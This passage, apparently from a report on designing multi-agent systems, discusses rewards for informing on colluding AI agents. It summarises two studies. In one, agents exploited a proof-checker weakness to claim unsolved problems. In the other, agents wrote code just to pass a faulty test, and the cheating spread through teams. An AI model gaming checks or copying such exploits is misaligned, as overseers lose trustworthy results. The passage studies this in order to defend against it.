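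The design assumes that each agent has its own interests. If one company owns both colluders, informing only moves 60 points between its accounts. The design also doesn't work against tacit collusion, because the agents have made no agreement that one of them could report. Rewards for informing are therefore most useful against agreements between agents with different owners.

### Agents that report without a reward

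Some agents report cheating even when nobody pays them to. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems. The agents wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and shared their results. Their instructions told them not to cheat. The first accepted solution to a problem closed it to the other agents.

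After the agents had solved 37 problems, one of them found a weakness in the system that checked the proofs. Within about 27 minutes the exploit had spread, and agents had used it to claim the remaining 34 problems. About 9 per cent of the agents exploited the weakness, and another 5 per cent did so after first following the rules. About 24 per cent, or roughly five in eight of those that knew of the cheating, reported it or warned others. The other 62 per cent never learned of it. The researchers had not instructed agents to speak up, and Kumari mentions no reward for doing so.

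The reports did not stop the cheating. The agents could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and nobody was monitoring the feedback channel as the reports came in. Still, the result is evidence that copies of one model do not always behave alike. It comes from a single group of agents, so the proportions could be quite different with another model or task.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how cheating spreads in controlled experiments. Agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. They could fail the test, report it, or cheat by writing code just to satisfy it, which broke their instructions. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent cheated when working alone, compared with 94 per cent of those in teams who had seen that the system had accepted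 a teammate's cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

When the shared record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate who wrote the cheat, 68 per cent of agents still copied it, down from 96 per cent. The agents had no deposits to lose, so this does not test whether slashing would have deterred them. But it suggests that publicising a penalty can also teach other agents how to cheat. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would prevent this.

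Warnings from honest agents worked better, but less so once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that the system had not yet labelled, while 82 per cent copied one that it had already accepted. In another experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends warning the team before the system accepts any work. The engineer could do this by treating each report as provisional until the other reviewers have had time to object, as a bonded challenge already requires.
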